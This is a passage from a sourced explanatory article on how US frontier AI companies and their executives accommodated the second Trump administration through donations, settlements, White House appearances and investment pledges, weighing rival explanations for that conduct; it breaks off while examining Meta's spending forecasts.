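# Frontier AI companies' political realignment under the second Trump administration

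## What changed for AI companies in January 2025

Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main US ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; Elon Musk's xAI; and Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models alongside its own. When Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025, these companies began dealing with a government whose leading officials treated much talk of AI safety as an excuse for regulation or censorship. Between late 2024 and the end of 2026, several of them gave money to causes close to the president, appeared at White House events, pledged large investments, sold chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar or less, and changed how they wrote about risk. Anthropic refused some of the government's demands, was penalized for it, and later partly reconciled with the administration. People disagree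 about why the companies behaved as they did and whether accommodation gave them influence or made them less independent.

### What the companies had agreed with the Biden administration

On 21 July 2023, President Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce voluntary commitments. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to AGORA's archive copy of the official fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). xAI, which Musk had announced that month, was not among them. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) names the executives who attended, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and Brad Smith, president of Microsoft. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration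 Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight pledges by AI companies. The first was to "red-team" new models, which means having people deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies agreed to check whether a model could copy itself, help someone build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or help find and exploit software flaws, and to check for bias and discrimination. They promised to share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and to guard their unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that determine a model's output and that a thief could use to run it. They also agreed to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses, develop ways of marking AI-made audio and images, and publish reports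 on what each major new model could and could not do. The last two pledges were to research societal risks and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The pledges in that document that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement included no way to enforce the commitments.

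On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which introduced a binding duty to report. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The section directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the largest models to report to the government, on a continuing basis, their training activities and the security around them, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a training run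 would pass 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

Section 4.2 was a disclosure rule. It set no standard that a model had to meet, and it gave no official the power to stop a release.

The third arrangement was again voluntary. The Biden administration had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. (The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025.) So in January 2025 the companies were under one federal reporting duty written specifically for frontier models, and their other safety agreements with the federal government were voluntary.

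### The new line, from January to July 2025

Trump ended the reporting duty on his first day. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 of the previous administration's orders and memoranda, with Biden's AI order listed as the 59th item. The opening section gives reasons related to diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, but does not mention AI.

The administration gave its reasons three days later in a second order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It made "global AI dominance" the policy of the United States. It required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with that policy. They had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and 180 days to write an action plan.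 The text mentions safety only in the title of Biden's order. In a fact sheet issued the same day, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the administration used strong language about Biden's reporting requirements, describing them as burdensome and as government control over AI development.

That fact sheet also attributes the revocation to the order of 23 January, and some later accounts repeat the date. But Trump's report to Congress, *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025), attributes it to the order of 20 January.

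Neither order mentioned the commitments the companies had made voluntarily in July 2023. By their terms, those commitments still stood, because the regulation that was supposed to replace them had not arrived. After January 2025, each company chose whether to keep testing its models and publishing the results, which is part of why the companies' conduct over the following two years is informative about their motives.

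Vice President JD Vance explained the policy at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must stay free of ideological bias, and AI policy would favour workers (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The line people remembered was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Vance also declined to sign the summit's final statement (Deseret News, 2025).

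Another passage was probably more important for the companies. Vance said that those pressing hardest for regulation were very often established firms. When a large incumbent requests safety rules, he argued, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is the charge of regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the firms it covers, for example by burdening their rivals. Vance named no company, but several frontier companies had spent 2023 asking governments for rules, and the vice president had now given a reason to distrust any that continued. Near the end he added that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", and that it was a matter of focus.

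Supporters of the speech made arguments that did not depend on the companies' standing with the president. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* that layers of precautionary rules had left Europe without technology companies of its own and that similar rules would make America lose ground to China. At the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Richards (2025) called the move away from safety debates a much-needed change and noted that Vance's points fitted the Chamber's own goals well.

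The action plan appeared on 23 July 2025. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote it, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The text is available in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Much of it is about removing rules. Agencies were to find and repeal regulations that hindered AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funds. They were also to review investigations opened under Biden by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator. NIST was to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

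Under the plan, the government was also to contract only with developers of large language models whose systems were objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". Trump signed three orders the same day, on "woke" AI, exports of American AI and data centres, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*. Companies had just been freed from a reporting duty, but they now faced a condition on selling to the government, and officials would decide what counted as bias.

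The plan included more technical safety work than Vance's speech would have suggested. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence. They recommended research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control and robustness to attack, along with more testing, much of it through CAISI. They now justified this work on grounds of national security and reliable performance. In 2025 the administration was hostile mostly to regulation and the vocabulary of safety, and a company could win its support by describing the same tests as security work. In 2026 the administration went further and adopted voluntary federal oversight for frontier models, which includes some tasks that resemble those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling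 Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### The officials

Sacks, a venture capitalist, joined the White House in January 2025 as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, which the press shortened to "AI czar". He said a "doomer industrial complex" used fear to capture regulation, as quoted in the Platformer column *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. By May 2026 Sacks had left the job to join the president's council of science and technology advisers, an outside body with less direct authority. Kratsios, who co-wrote the action plan with him, took charge of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

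Three cabinet members had direct power over things the companies wanted. Howard Lutnick became Secretary of Commerce in February 2025. His department contains CAISI and the bureau that administers export controls, which require companies to get a licence before supplying certain products abroad or to foreign nationals. Scott Bessent became Secretary of the Treasury in January 2025. Pete Hegseth took over the Department of Defense the same month. That department, which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025, is a large customer for AI and can shut a supplier out of military work.

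### Terms and rival explanations

*Accommodation* here means changing conduct, spending or wording in the direction an administration wants, whether or not it asked and whatever the motive. *Resistance* means openly refusing or contesting a demand or policy, including in court. *Political exchange* is narrower than accommodation. It means a company gives a government something it values and expects favourable treatment in return, without an explicit bargain. An explicit bargain over an official act could be bribery, so both sides have good reason to leave nothing in writing.

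Four explanations compete in each of the cases that follow.

| Explanation | Why the company acts | What would support it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour-seeking | It wants something that officials can grant | A gift or pledge shortly before a decision the company has asked for; no similar gift to earlier presidents | No decision pending, or equal generosity in the past |
| Fear of punishment | It expects to lose something if it does not act | A change soon after a threat, or after a penalty on a rival; the most exposed firms move furthest | A change that came before any threat |
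| Sincere agreement | Its leaders think the policy is right | The same views in public before the 2024 election, and loyalty to them when they become costly | Views that first appear after the election |
| Commercial or competitive motives | The conduct pays under any president | The same conduct under Biden, or towards foreign governments and private customers | Conduct that makes no business sense without a federal audience |

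Timing is the easiest evidence to collect, but it can mislead. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded each sentence of 14 texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025 for signs of excessive trust in technology. The executives differed widely, but such trust became more common overall after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, two years before Trump's second election. The sample is small, and Pérez-Urbina presents the scores as rough guides to closer reading. Still, a company that sounded more optimistic in 2025 than in 2023 may have been following an existing trend. A favourable decision after a gift is also weak evidence by itself that the gift influenced it, because the policy of January 2025 favoured AI developers in general, including those that had given nothing.

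Explicit requests are better evidence because they establish what the government wanted and when, but they rarely appear outside contracts and court filings. A company that received no such request may still have felt pressure, since after Vance's speech in Paris it could predict how the administration would react to a call for safety regulation.

The most useful comparisons are between companies under the same pressure. The reporting duty ended for all of them on the same day, and they all read the same action plan. If one refused a demand that its rivals accepted, the cause has to be something particular to the firms, such as their leaders' beliefs or how much they stood to lose. Companies did differ in how much they stood to lose: Google and Meta, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, were defending federal antitrust suits when Trump took office. Where companies with very different amounts at stake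 all did the same thing, a commercial motive or simple imitation becomes more likely.

In July 2023 many of these companies had stood beside a Democratic president and adopted his administration's language of safety, security and trust. By the definition above, that was also accommodation, at least in part. Large firms try to stay on good terms with whoever governs, and some of what these companies did after January 2025 would probably have happened in another form under a different president. Favour-seeking and fear have to explain the rest: the kinds of payment, the sums and the changes of position that had no counterpart under Biden.

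## Money for the inauguration, the president's super PAC and the White House ballroom

### The inauguration

Companies have donated to presidential inaugurations for decades, and the donations for January 2025 were unusual mainly in size. Trump's inaugural committee raised $239 million after refunds, compared with $107 million for his first in 2017 and nearly $62 million for Biden's, which held a smaller ceremony during the pandemic, according to Schouten, Wright and Matthews in *Donald Trump raised nearly $240 million for his inauguration*. The law bars foreign contributions to these committees but does not limit the size of donations. A committee must name donors of $200 or more within 90 days, but it does not have to disclose how it spent the money or what will happen to any left over.

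Meta, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million to the inauguration, as did Amazon, which sells computing to AI developers, and Nvidia, which designs the chips they train models on. *Big Tech Embraces Trump*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, ties another $1 million to Musk's companies. The group's *Robo-Trump* attributes a gift of that size to X, the social network that Musk merged with xAI in March 2025. The AI search company Perplexity also gave $1 million. Scott Nover reported that its chief business officer said the company wanted to "be a good partner to the administration".

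Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration. OpenAI itself did not donate, although Axios' *Companies line up to fund Trump's inauguration* (2024) and other press reports attributed the money to the company. Altman had mostly supported Democrats, and this was the largest direct political contribution he had ever made, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. He said he was eager to support Trump's efforts to keep America ahead in AI. Officials who dealt with OpenAI would still have known that Altman had donated.

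The committee's first filing also understated some gifts. NOTUS's *Major Corporations Reported Bigger Donations to Trump's Inauguration Than His Committee Disclosed* compared federal documents and found that Amazon, Microsoft and General Motors had told Congress they gave more than the committee reported, in some cases hundreds of thousands of dollars more. The committee later amended its reports. Seventeen Democratic lawmakers then asked how the errors had happened, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats raise concerns over donation 'discrepancies' from largest donors*.

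Some donors watched the swearing-in from inside the Capitol Rotunda, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon. Public Citizen lists Altman, Musk and Google's Sundar Pichai among the other technology executives who attended. In 2017, donors' benefits depended on the size of their gifts. The Center for Public Integrity worked out that Microsoft's $500,000 gift that year, half of it in products and services, would have earned tickets to much the same events as a $1 million gift. In 2025, attendance did not closely match the size of donations. TikTok's chief executive attended, although Public Citizen credits its parent company with only $50,000, while Nvidia gave $1 million and has no executive on the list.

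A million dollars is a trivial sum for companies of this size, and part of it was routine. Microsoft had given $500,000 each to Biden's inauguration and Trump's first, but routine giving doesn't explain the increase. GZERO Media found that Google had more than tripled its previous gifts. The identical $1 million figures look a lot like imitation. Once Meta and Amazon had each promised that much, a rival that gave nothing would have stood out.

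The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) goes further and argues that the industry's early spending on Trump produced clear "returns" in influence over policy. There is little evidence that the inaugural gifts did so. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, pointed out that Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, submitted advice on the AI action plan in early 2025. But the White House had invited advice from industry and academia generally, whether or not they had donated to the inauguration.

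### The Brockmans and MAGA Inc.

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. MAGA Inc. is the main one supporting Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave it $12.5 million on the same day in September 2025, according to Market Realist. Their $25 million was about a quarter of the $102 million that MAGA Inc. raised in the second half of that year, a total reported in Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI's Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). Brockman's largest previous political donation was $5,400 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

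Brockman told Wired that he gave because of AI policy, not party loyalty. According to Gizmodo's account, he regards himself as apolitical and wanted to encourage government support for AI at a time of bad publicity. The couple gave another $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates from both parties. That gift supports his explanation, because someone who cared only about pleasing the president would have had little reason to make it.

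Still, an interest in AI policy does not rule out political exchange, because policy was what the administration had to offer. Brockman's gift came two months after the action plan and about three months before Trump's order against state AI laws. He may have given it to thank the administration for past decisions, to encourage similar ones, or both. He had given almost nothing to politics before the 2024 election, so there is no earlier pattern to compare it with.

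In June 2026 OpenAI stated that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views", as Stan (2026) reported in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. Ten days later Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction Leading the Future had caused and had no plans to give it more. The super PAC had announced a second $25 million from the couple for 2026, but it never received the money. Some employees had criticized the first donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation, and in July a group of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. The donations therefore caused conflict inside the company, though the dispute Stan describes was about Leading the Future, not the gift to MAGA Inc.

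Tools for Humanity, another company Altman co-founded, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million a week before the inauguration. The Brennan Center found no other contribution by that company in federal campaign filings.

It is unclear what donors to MAGA Inc. are paying for, since the Constitution bars Trump from running again. The super PAC raised $305 million in the year after the election, 96 percent of it from donors of $1 million or more, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). MAGA Inc.'s *FEC FORM 3X* (2026), filed on 3 December, reports spending of $471.2 million in 2026. PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?* counts $44.1 million spent supporting or opposing candidates for Congress, which would be less than a tenth of that total. Trump has called the fund "my money that I control", although Crosby and Sims (2026) note in *How MAGA Inc.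 raised so much money* that the law forbids him to control it directly. Donors who believed him would have seen their contributions as gifts to the president.

Crosby and Sims also collected cases in which a donor wanted one particular decision. The tobacco company Reynolds American gave $5 million in April 2026, its executives met Trump two days later, and within a week the government had allowed it to sell fruit-flavoured vapes. Crosby and Sims caution that correlation is not causation. Nothing so specific has come to light about the Brockmans' gift, and the AI policies that followed it applied to the whole industry.

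### Settlements with Meta, X and YouTube

Trump sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in July 2021 for suspending his accounts after the attack on the Capitol, and all three cases led to settlements in 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook, agreed in January to pay $25 million, including $22 million for his future presidential library. X, as Musk had renamed Twitter, agreed in February to pay about $10 million. YouTube, which Google owns, agreed in September to pay $24.5 million. Court filings cited in *The Winklevoss twins and Big Tobacco are on the list of donors* (Funk, 2025) show that $22 million of YouTube's payment went to the Trust for the National Mall, a charity that can help pay for the White House ballroom.

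The companies settled Trump's lawsuits after he had returned to the presidency and taken charge of the agencies that regulate them. Companies often settle weak claims to save legal costs, but that does not easily explain why these suits went on for more than three years first. A federal judge had dismissed the one against Twitter in 2022, reasoning that the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government and not private companies, and the law had not moved noticeably in Trump's favour by 2025. Meta and Google had antitrust suits pending, so fear of punishment and hope of a favour are both plausible motives. Fear is a poor explanation for X, because Musk was then one of Trump's closest advisers.

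### The ballroom

In October 2025 Trump had the East Wing of the White House demolished to make room for a ballroom, which he said he and his friends would pay for. The White House named 37 donors that month but not the amounts they gave. The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and the data company Palantir. It did not include Nvidia, even though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had publicly discussed its donation. An official told Funk that some donors did not want their names published until disclosure rules required it.

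The amounts came out a year later, when the Washington Post obtained the fundraisers' internal spreadsheet. It listed 67 donations above $10,000, totaling $333 million, and other records showed that donors of at least $77 million had asked for anonymity, according to the passage quoted by Gruber (2026) in *Secret Documents Reveal Donors Behind $330 Million for Trump's Ballroom*. *Trump's Suck-Up Ballroom Donors Are Finally Unmasked* (Ewall-Wice, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Apple had pledged $25 million each, Microsoft $10 million, and Amazon and Meta $5 million each. Google's entry was the $22 million from the YouTube settlement, not an additional payment.

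Technology companies and their executives committed more than $126 million to the White House ballroom, over a third of the total and more than any other industry, according to *BOMBSHELL DOCS* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the largest technology companies. *Leaked list shows what Microsoft, Amazon and other tech giants are giving* (Bishop, 2026) explains that campaign finance limits and disclosure rules do not apply to such gifts. Biden had no similar project, so the ballroom gifts are harder to attribute to habit than the inaugural ones.

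In December 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Dave Min and nine other Democrats wrote to seven corporate donors to the White House ballroom to ask whether they had given in exchange for anything. *Warren, Min Release New Details on Trump Ballroom Donations by Giant Corporations* (2026), published by Warren's office, quotes the answers. Microsoft said a fundraiser had contacted it about a possible donation. Amazon said it had been in touch with the fundraising group since August 2025 and had discussed possible amounts and a planned donor dinner, which took place at the White House on 15 October. Meta said only that it was giving to the Trust for the National Mall, and described the charity's work.

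Warren's office emphasized that Meta and Nvidia "did not deny" an exchange. That is weak evidence, since lawyers may advise a company not to answer such a question whatever the truth. Comcast, the cable company, answered that it expected nothing in return. Microsoft's and Amazon's accounts are more informative, because they show that both companies were in contact with fundraisers before giving and that a fundraiser approached Microsoft. Meredith O'Rourke, the finance director of Trump's 2024 campaign, led the fundraising and reportedly kept him informed about who had donated, according to the Brennan Center. If so, a company that turned her down could expect the president to notice. Microsoft had a particular reason to worry, because Trump had publicly called on it to fire its president of global affairs, Lisa Monaco, a former senior Justice Department official under Biden.

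The donors and the White House deny that the donations were made in exchange for government favors. After the leak, Nvidia said that its support for the United States was "independent of any business interests". Davis Ingle, a White House spokesman, spoke of "fake conflicts of interests" and said the same critics would complain if taxpayers were paying (Sunil, 2026, *Nvidia, Apple each donated $25 million for Trump's White House ballroom*). The Post noted that its reporting did not show that any donation had led to government action (Raw Story, 2026, *6 shock revelations as Trump's secret ballroom donors exposed in explosive report*).

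### What Public Citizen's contract tally measures

Public Citizen's *BALLROOM BILLIONS*, by Golinger, O'Grady and Claypool, is the best-known attempt to put a figure on what donors received. It found that 14 of 27 corporate donors had received new or increased government contracts, worth $50.5 billion, in the six months to May 2026. Lockheed Martin, which makes fighter jets, accounts for $43.8 billion and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton for $4.2 billion, together 95 percent of the total. Microsoft and Google together account for less than 1 percent.

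*Banquet of Greed*, a November 2025 Public Citizen report by Weissman, Tanglis and colleagues, added up the donors' government contracts since the 2021 fiscal year. For companies that also appear in the later report, the "new and increased" figure is the later running total minus the earlier one. Any company that keeps working for the government will therefore show an increase, whether or not it donated.

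Comparing each company with its own past is a fairer test. The earlier totals cover about five years, so dividing them by ten gives a rough half-year average. The gift sizes in this table come from Ewall-Wice.

| Donor | Ballroom gift | Average half-year of contracts, to November 2025 | New or increased contracts, six months to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $10 million | $19 billion | $43.8 billion |
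| Booz Allen Hamilton | not stated | $8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Palantir | $10 million | $233 million | $1.03 billion |
| Microsoft | $10 million | $230 million | $319 million |
| Amazon | $5 million | $63 million | $256 million |
| Google | $22 million (settlement) | $7 million | $16 million |
| Nvidia | $25 million | $1 million | none |
| Apple | $25 million | $0.2 million | none |
| Meta | $5 million | about $5,000 | none |

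Booz Allen did worse than its own five-year average. Most of the others did better than theirs, and Amazon and Palantir did about four times as well. That could be a sign of favour, but it could equally reflect growing federal demand for cloud computing and AI, and a five-year average understates the recent pace of any growing business. Defence orders also tend to come in large lots, so half a year is a short time to judge Lockheed by.

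Separating these possibilities would require the same figures for similar contractors that gave nothing, and Public Citizen has no such comparison group. If the non-donors' contracts grew just as fast, the gifts probably made no difference. Faster growth among donors would not by itself show that the gifts helped, because companies that depend on federal business have the most reason to give.

Nvidia, Apple and Meta pledged a combined $55 million and gained no contracts by this count. They sell little to the government directly and mostly want regulatory decisions from it, namely lower tariffs, permission to export chips and an end to antitrust cases. The tally leaves these out. The Tech Oversight Project points out that Nvidia gave nearly three months after reaching a deal with Trump to sell advanced chips to China. That deal is the kind of decision these companies want, but it came before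 the gift. The evidence on enforcement is mixed. Between the two Public Citizen reports, the consumer finance regulator closed an investigation of Meta, but the second report still lists the Federal Trade Commission's antitrust suit against the company and mentions no withdrawal.

Golinger and colleagues' narrower claim, that the gifts create conflicts of interest, is better supported. It requires only that a donor have business with the government when it gives. They found that 19 of the 27 donors had federal contracts and that 16 either faced federal enforcement actions or had faced actions that the administration suspended.

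### The companies that did not give

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not on the White House's list of 37 ballroom donors or Public Citizen's list of 27, and press accounts of the leaked spreadsheet mention no gift from any of them. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, included OpenAI among the companies she wanted Congress to investigate over the ballroom, but her group's summary of the leak mentions no donation from OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears as a corporate donor in Public Citizen's table of technology companies' gifts to Trump, which includes gifts as small as $250,000.

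OpenAI's leaders gave personally, however, and the gift from X counts for xAI's owner. Anthropic is therefore the only one of the six main frontier companies for which these accounts show no payment from the company, its owner or its top executives. The Campaign Legal Center does count it among the AI companies and investors that together gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Dario Amodei later brought up the lack of donations to Trump during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But Anthropic also disagreed with the administration about regulation, so it is hard to tell how much the lack of a donation mattered.

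## Investment pledges at the White House, from Stargate to the September 2025 dinner

During 2025 nearly every large AI company pledged to invest in the United States, often at an event where Trump could announce the figure or react to it. The pledges ran to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than the companies donated. Unlike donations, they mostly committed the companies to buying things for themselves, and much of the spending was already planned.

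### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, Trump announced a venture called Stargate at the White House. He appeared with Sam Altman of OpenAI; Larry Ellison, chairman of the cloud and software company Oracle; and Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Their companies and the Emirati investment firm MGX planned to build data centres for OpenAI, spending $100 billion at first and up to $500 billion by 2029, all of it private money. They also promised more than 100,000 American jobs. Trump called Stargate "the largest AI infrastructure project in history" and said he would use emergency declarations to speed up its electricity supply.

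Much of this was under way before Trump took office. OpenAI and Microsoft had used the name Stargate in 2024 for a planned $100 billion supercomputer, and the partners had worked on the new deal for months before the election. Ellison said at the announcement that ten data centres were already under construction in Abilene, Texas. A week before leaving office, Biden had signed an order opening federal land to AI data centres. OpenAI would very likely have tried to build on this scale under any president. Trump added a promise of help with electricity supply, and in return he could present the project as an achievement of his second day in office.

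Musk, who was advising Trump at the time, said almost immediately that the partners did not have the money. Altman denied it. SoftBank and OpenAI had reportedly committed $19 billion each and Oracle and MGX $7 billion each, a total of $52 billion, or about half of the first $100 billion and a tenth of the full $500 billion. The partners planned to borrow most of the rest. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that they had still not raised funds for the $500 billion budget, partly because of American trade policy. Musk had an obvious interest in embarrassing a rival, but he was right that most of the financing was not in place in January.

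Building sped up after that. In September 2025 OpenAI named five more American sites, bringing the planned total to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Doubts persisted, and in July 2026 the Russian trade site ServerNews, citing Data Center Knowledge, reported that the project faced serious risks and had yet to prove that it could become real infrastructure on the promised scale (*Stargate*, 2026). By November Oracle had secured all the financing it needed for its current round of building for OpenAI, partly from its own suppliers, according to ServerNews (*Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI*, 2026).

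The research group Epoch AI keeps a directory of large AI data centres, which is a more direct check on such promises than company announcements. Its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* entry lists the site as under construction in September 2026 and projects that by the end of 2028 it will have computing power equal to about 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Oracle owns the chips there and OpenAI uses them. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in August 2026 to lease the campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company. That lease alone covers as much capacity as was planned for all of Stargate in January 2025.

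The construction is real, but its financing and ownership differ from what Trump announced. Oracle and other landlords raise money and own the equipment, and OpenAI pays them to use it. This makes the $500 billion hard to audit, because a total could include both the money Oracle borrows to buy chips and the rent OpenAI later pays for them, and no official is responsible for deciding which counts.

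During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, OpenAI, Nvidia and others announced plans for a "Stargate UAE" data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Altman, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were in Saudi Arabia during the trip. The companies needed an export licence from the US government to ship advanced chips to the Gulf, and the administration had just scrapped a Biden rule that would have capped such shipments. The Emirates agreed to finance American data centres at least as large as those on their own soil. Of the investment announcements of 2025, this one comes closest to an explicit exchange, although the two governments were the main parties to it.

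### The dinner of 4 September 2025

Emily Goodin of McClatchy covered the dinner as the pool reporter, attending on behalf of the rest of the press and sending out notes during the evening (Goodin 2025, *Pool Reports of September 4, 2025*). Trump had planned to hold it in the Rose Garden, but it rained heavily all afternoon, so staff set up the State Dining Room instead, with 33 places around one long table and a microphone at each. Trump sat in the centre, between his wife and Mark Zuckerberg. Bill Gates sat next to the first lady. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sat across from the president, beside Sundar Pichai. Reporters were in the room from 7:08 to 7:33 pm.

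Trump began by telling the guests that his administration was "making it very easy for you in terms of electric capacity" and getting them their permits. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Basks in Tech Leaders' Spending Vows at White House Dinner* (2025) identifies electricity as a key concern of companies building data centres for AI.

Trump then asked the chief executives how much they would invest in the United States over the next few years, Deseret News reported. Zuckerberg answered "something like, I don't know, at least $600 billion" through 2028, according to Engadget. "That's a lot," Trump replied. Tim Cook of Apple also said $600 billion, according to Storyboard18's *‘How much money?’* (2025). Pichai said $250 billion for Google, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said up to $80 billion a year.

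These figures cover different periods and different kinds of spending, so adding them up would be meaningless. Some had also been announced earlier. Apple had raised its pledge to $600 billion a month before, adding $100 billion to the amount it pledged in February. Microsoft had said on 3 January 2025, while Biden was still president, that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its current financial year, more than half of it in the United States.

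The executives also thanked the president, and several credited him for their plans. Cook thanked him for "setting the tone such that we could make a major investment", according to Axios' *Big Tech elite lavish praise on Trump at White House dinner*. Altman called Trump's support for business "a very refreshing change" and said America's long lead in AI would not be happening without him. Nadella, Gates and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD made similar remarks.

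The week of the dinner, a judge imposed much lighter penalties on Google for its search monopoly than the Justice Department wanted. Pichai said he was glad the case was over, and Trump replied that Biden had prosecuted it, according to TheWrap's *Tech CEOs Heap Praise on Trump During White House Dinner* (2025). But Trump's own Justice Department filed the suit in October 2020, and in his second term it sought the tougher penalties.

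Trump made his clearest offer of the evening when a reporter asked about tariffs. He said he would soon put a "fairly substantial tariff" on imported semiconductors, but that companies building or planning to build in the United States would not pay it. AI data centres consist largely of imported chips, and Apple makes most of its devices abroad, so an exemption could be worth billions of dollars to these guests.

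*Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump’s high-profile tech dinner* (Smith, 2025) lists the guests. Altman and Greg Brockman attended from OpenAI. Brockman came with his wife, Anna, and eight days later the couple made their $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. Zuckerberg brought Alexandr Wang, his new head of AI. Unusually for a discussion of industrial investment, the guests also included political figures such as Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, and Meredith O'Rourke, the ballroom fundraiser.

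Nobody on the guest list came from Anthropic or xAI. Musk, who had fallen out with Trump that summer, said he had been invited but could not attend. Huang was also absent, though Smith notes that he tends to skip such gatherings and prefers to meet people alone. Anthropic was at odds with the administration over regulation by then, but the list does not show whether the company was invited.

### Meta's $600 billion against its accounts

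As reporters were leaving, a live microphone picked up Zuckerberg apologizing to Trump. "Sorry, I wasn't ready," he said, "I wasn't sure what number you wanted to go with." Many people took this as proof that he had invented the figure to please the president. Zuckerberg posted that Meta had more than one figure and that he had given the lower one, which ran through 2028, according to Particle.news' *Meta's $600 Billion U.S. Pledge Clarified After White House Hot-Mic Moment*. Even if the number was genuine, the phrase "you wanted" suggests Zuckerberg thought Trump had a preference about which one to announce.

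A few days later, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that the figure was the "total envelope" of Meta's planned US spending from 2025 through 2028, including hiring and operating costs as well as data centres, as reported in TheCFO's *Meta CFO clarifies Mark Zuckerberg’s $600bn AI investment*. The pledge therefore included salaries Meta was already paying in California and spending from the first eight months of 2025, before Zuckerberg spoke.

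Meta's published spending forecasts help show how much of its pledge was new. On 30 July 2025, five weeks before the dinner, Meta (2025) told investors to expect capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) of $66 billion to $72 billion that year. That was about $30 billion more than in 2024. The company expected a similar increase in 2026, which implies spending of about $99 billion that year.

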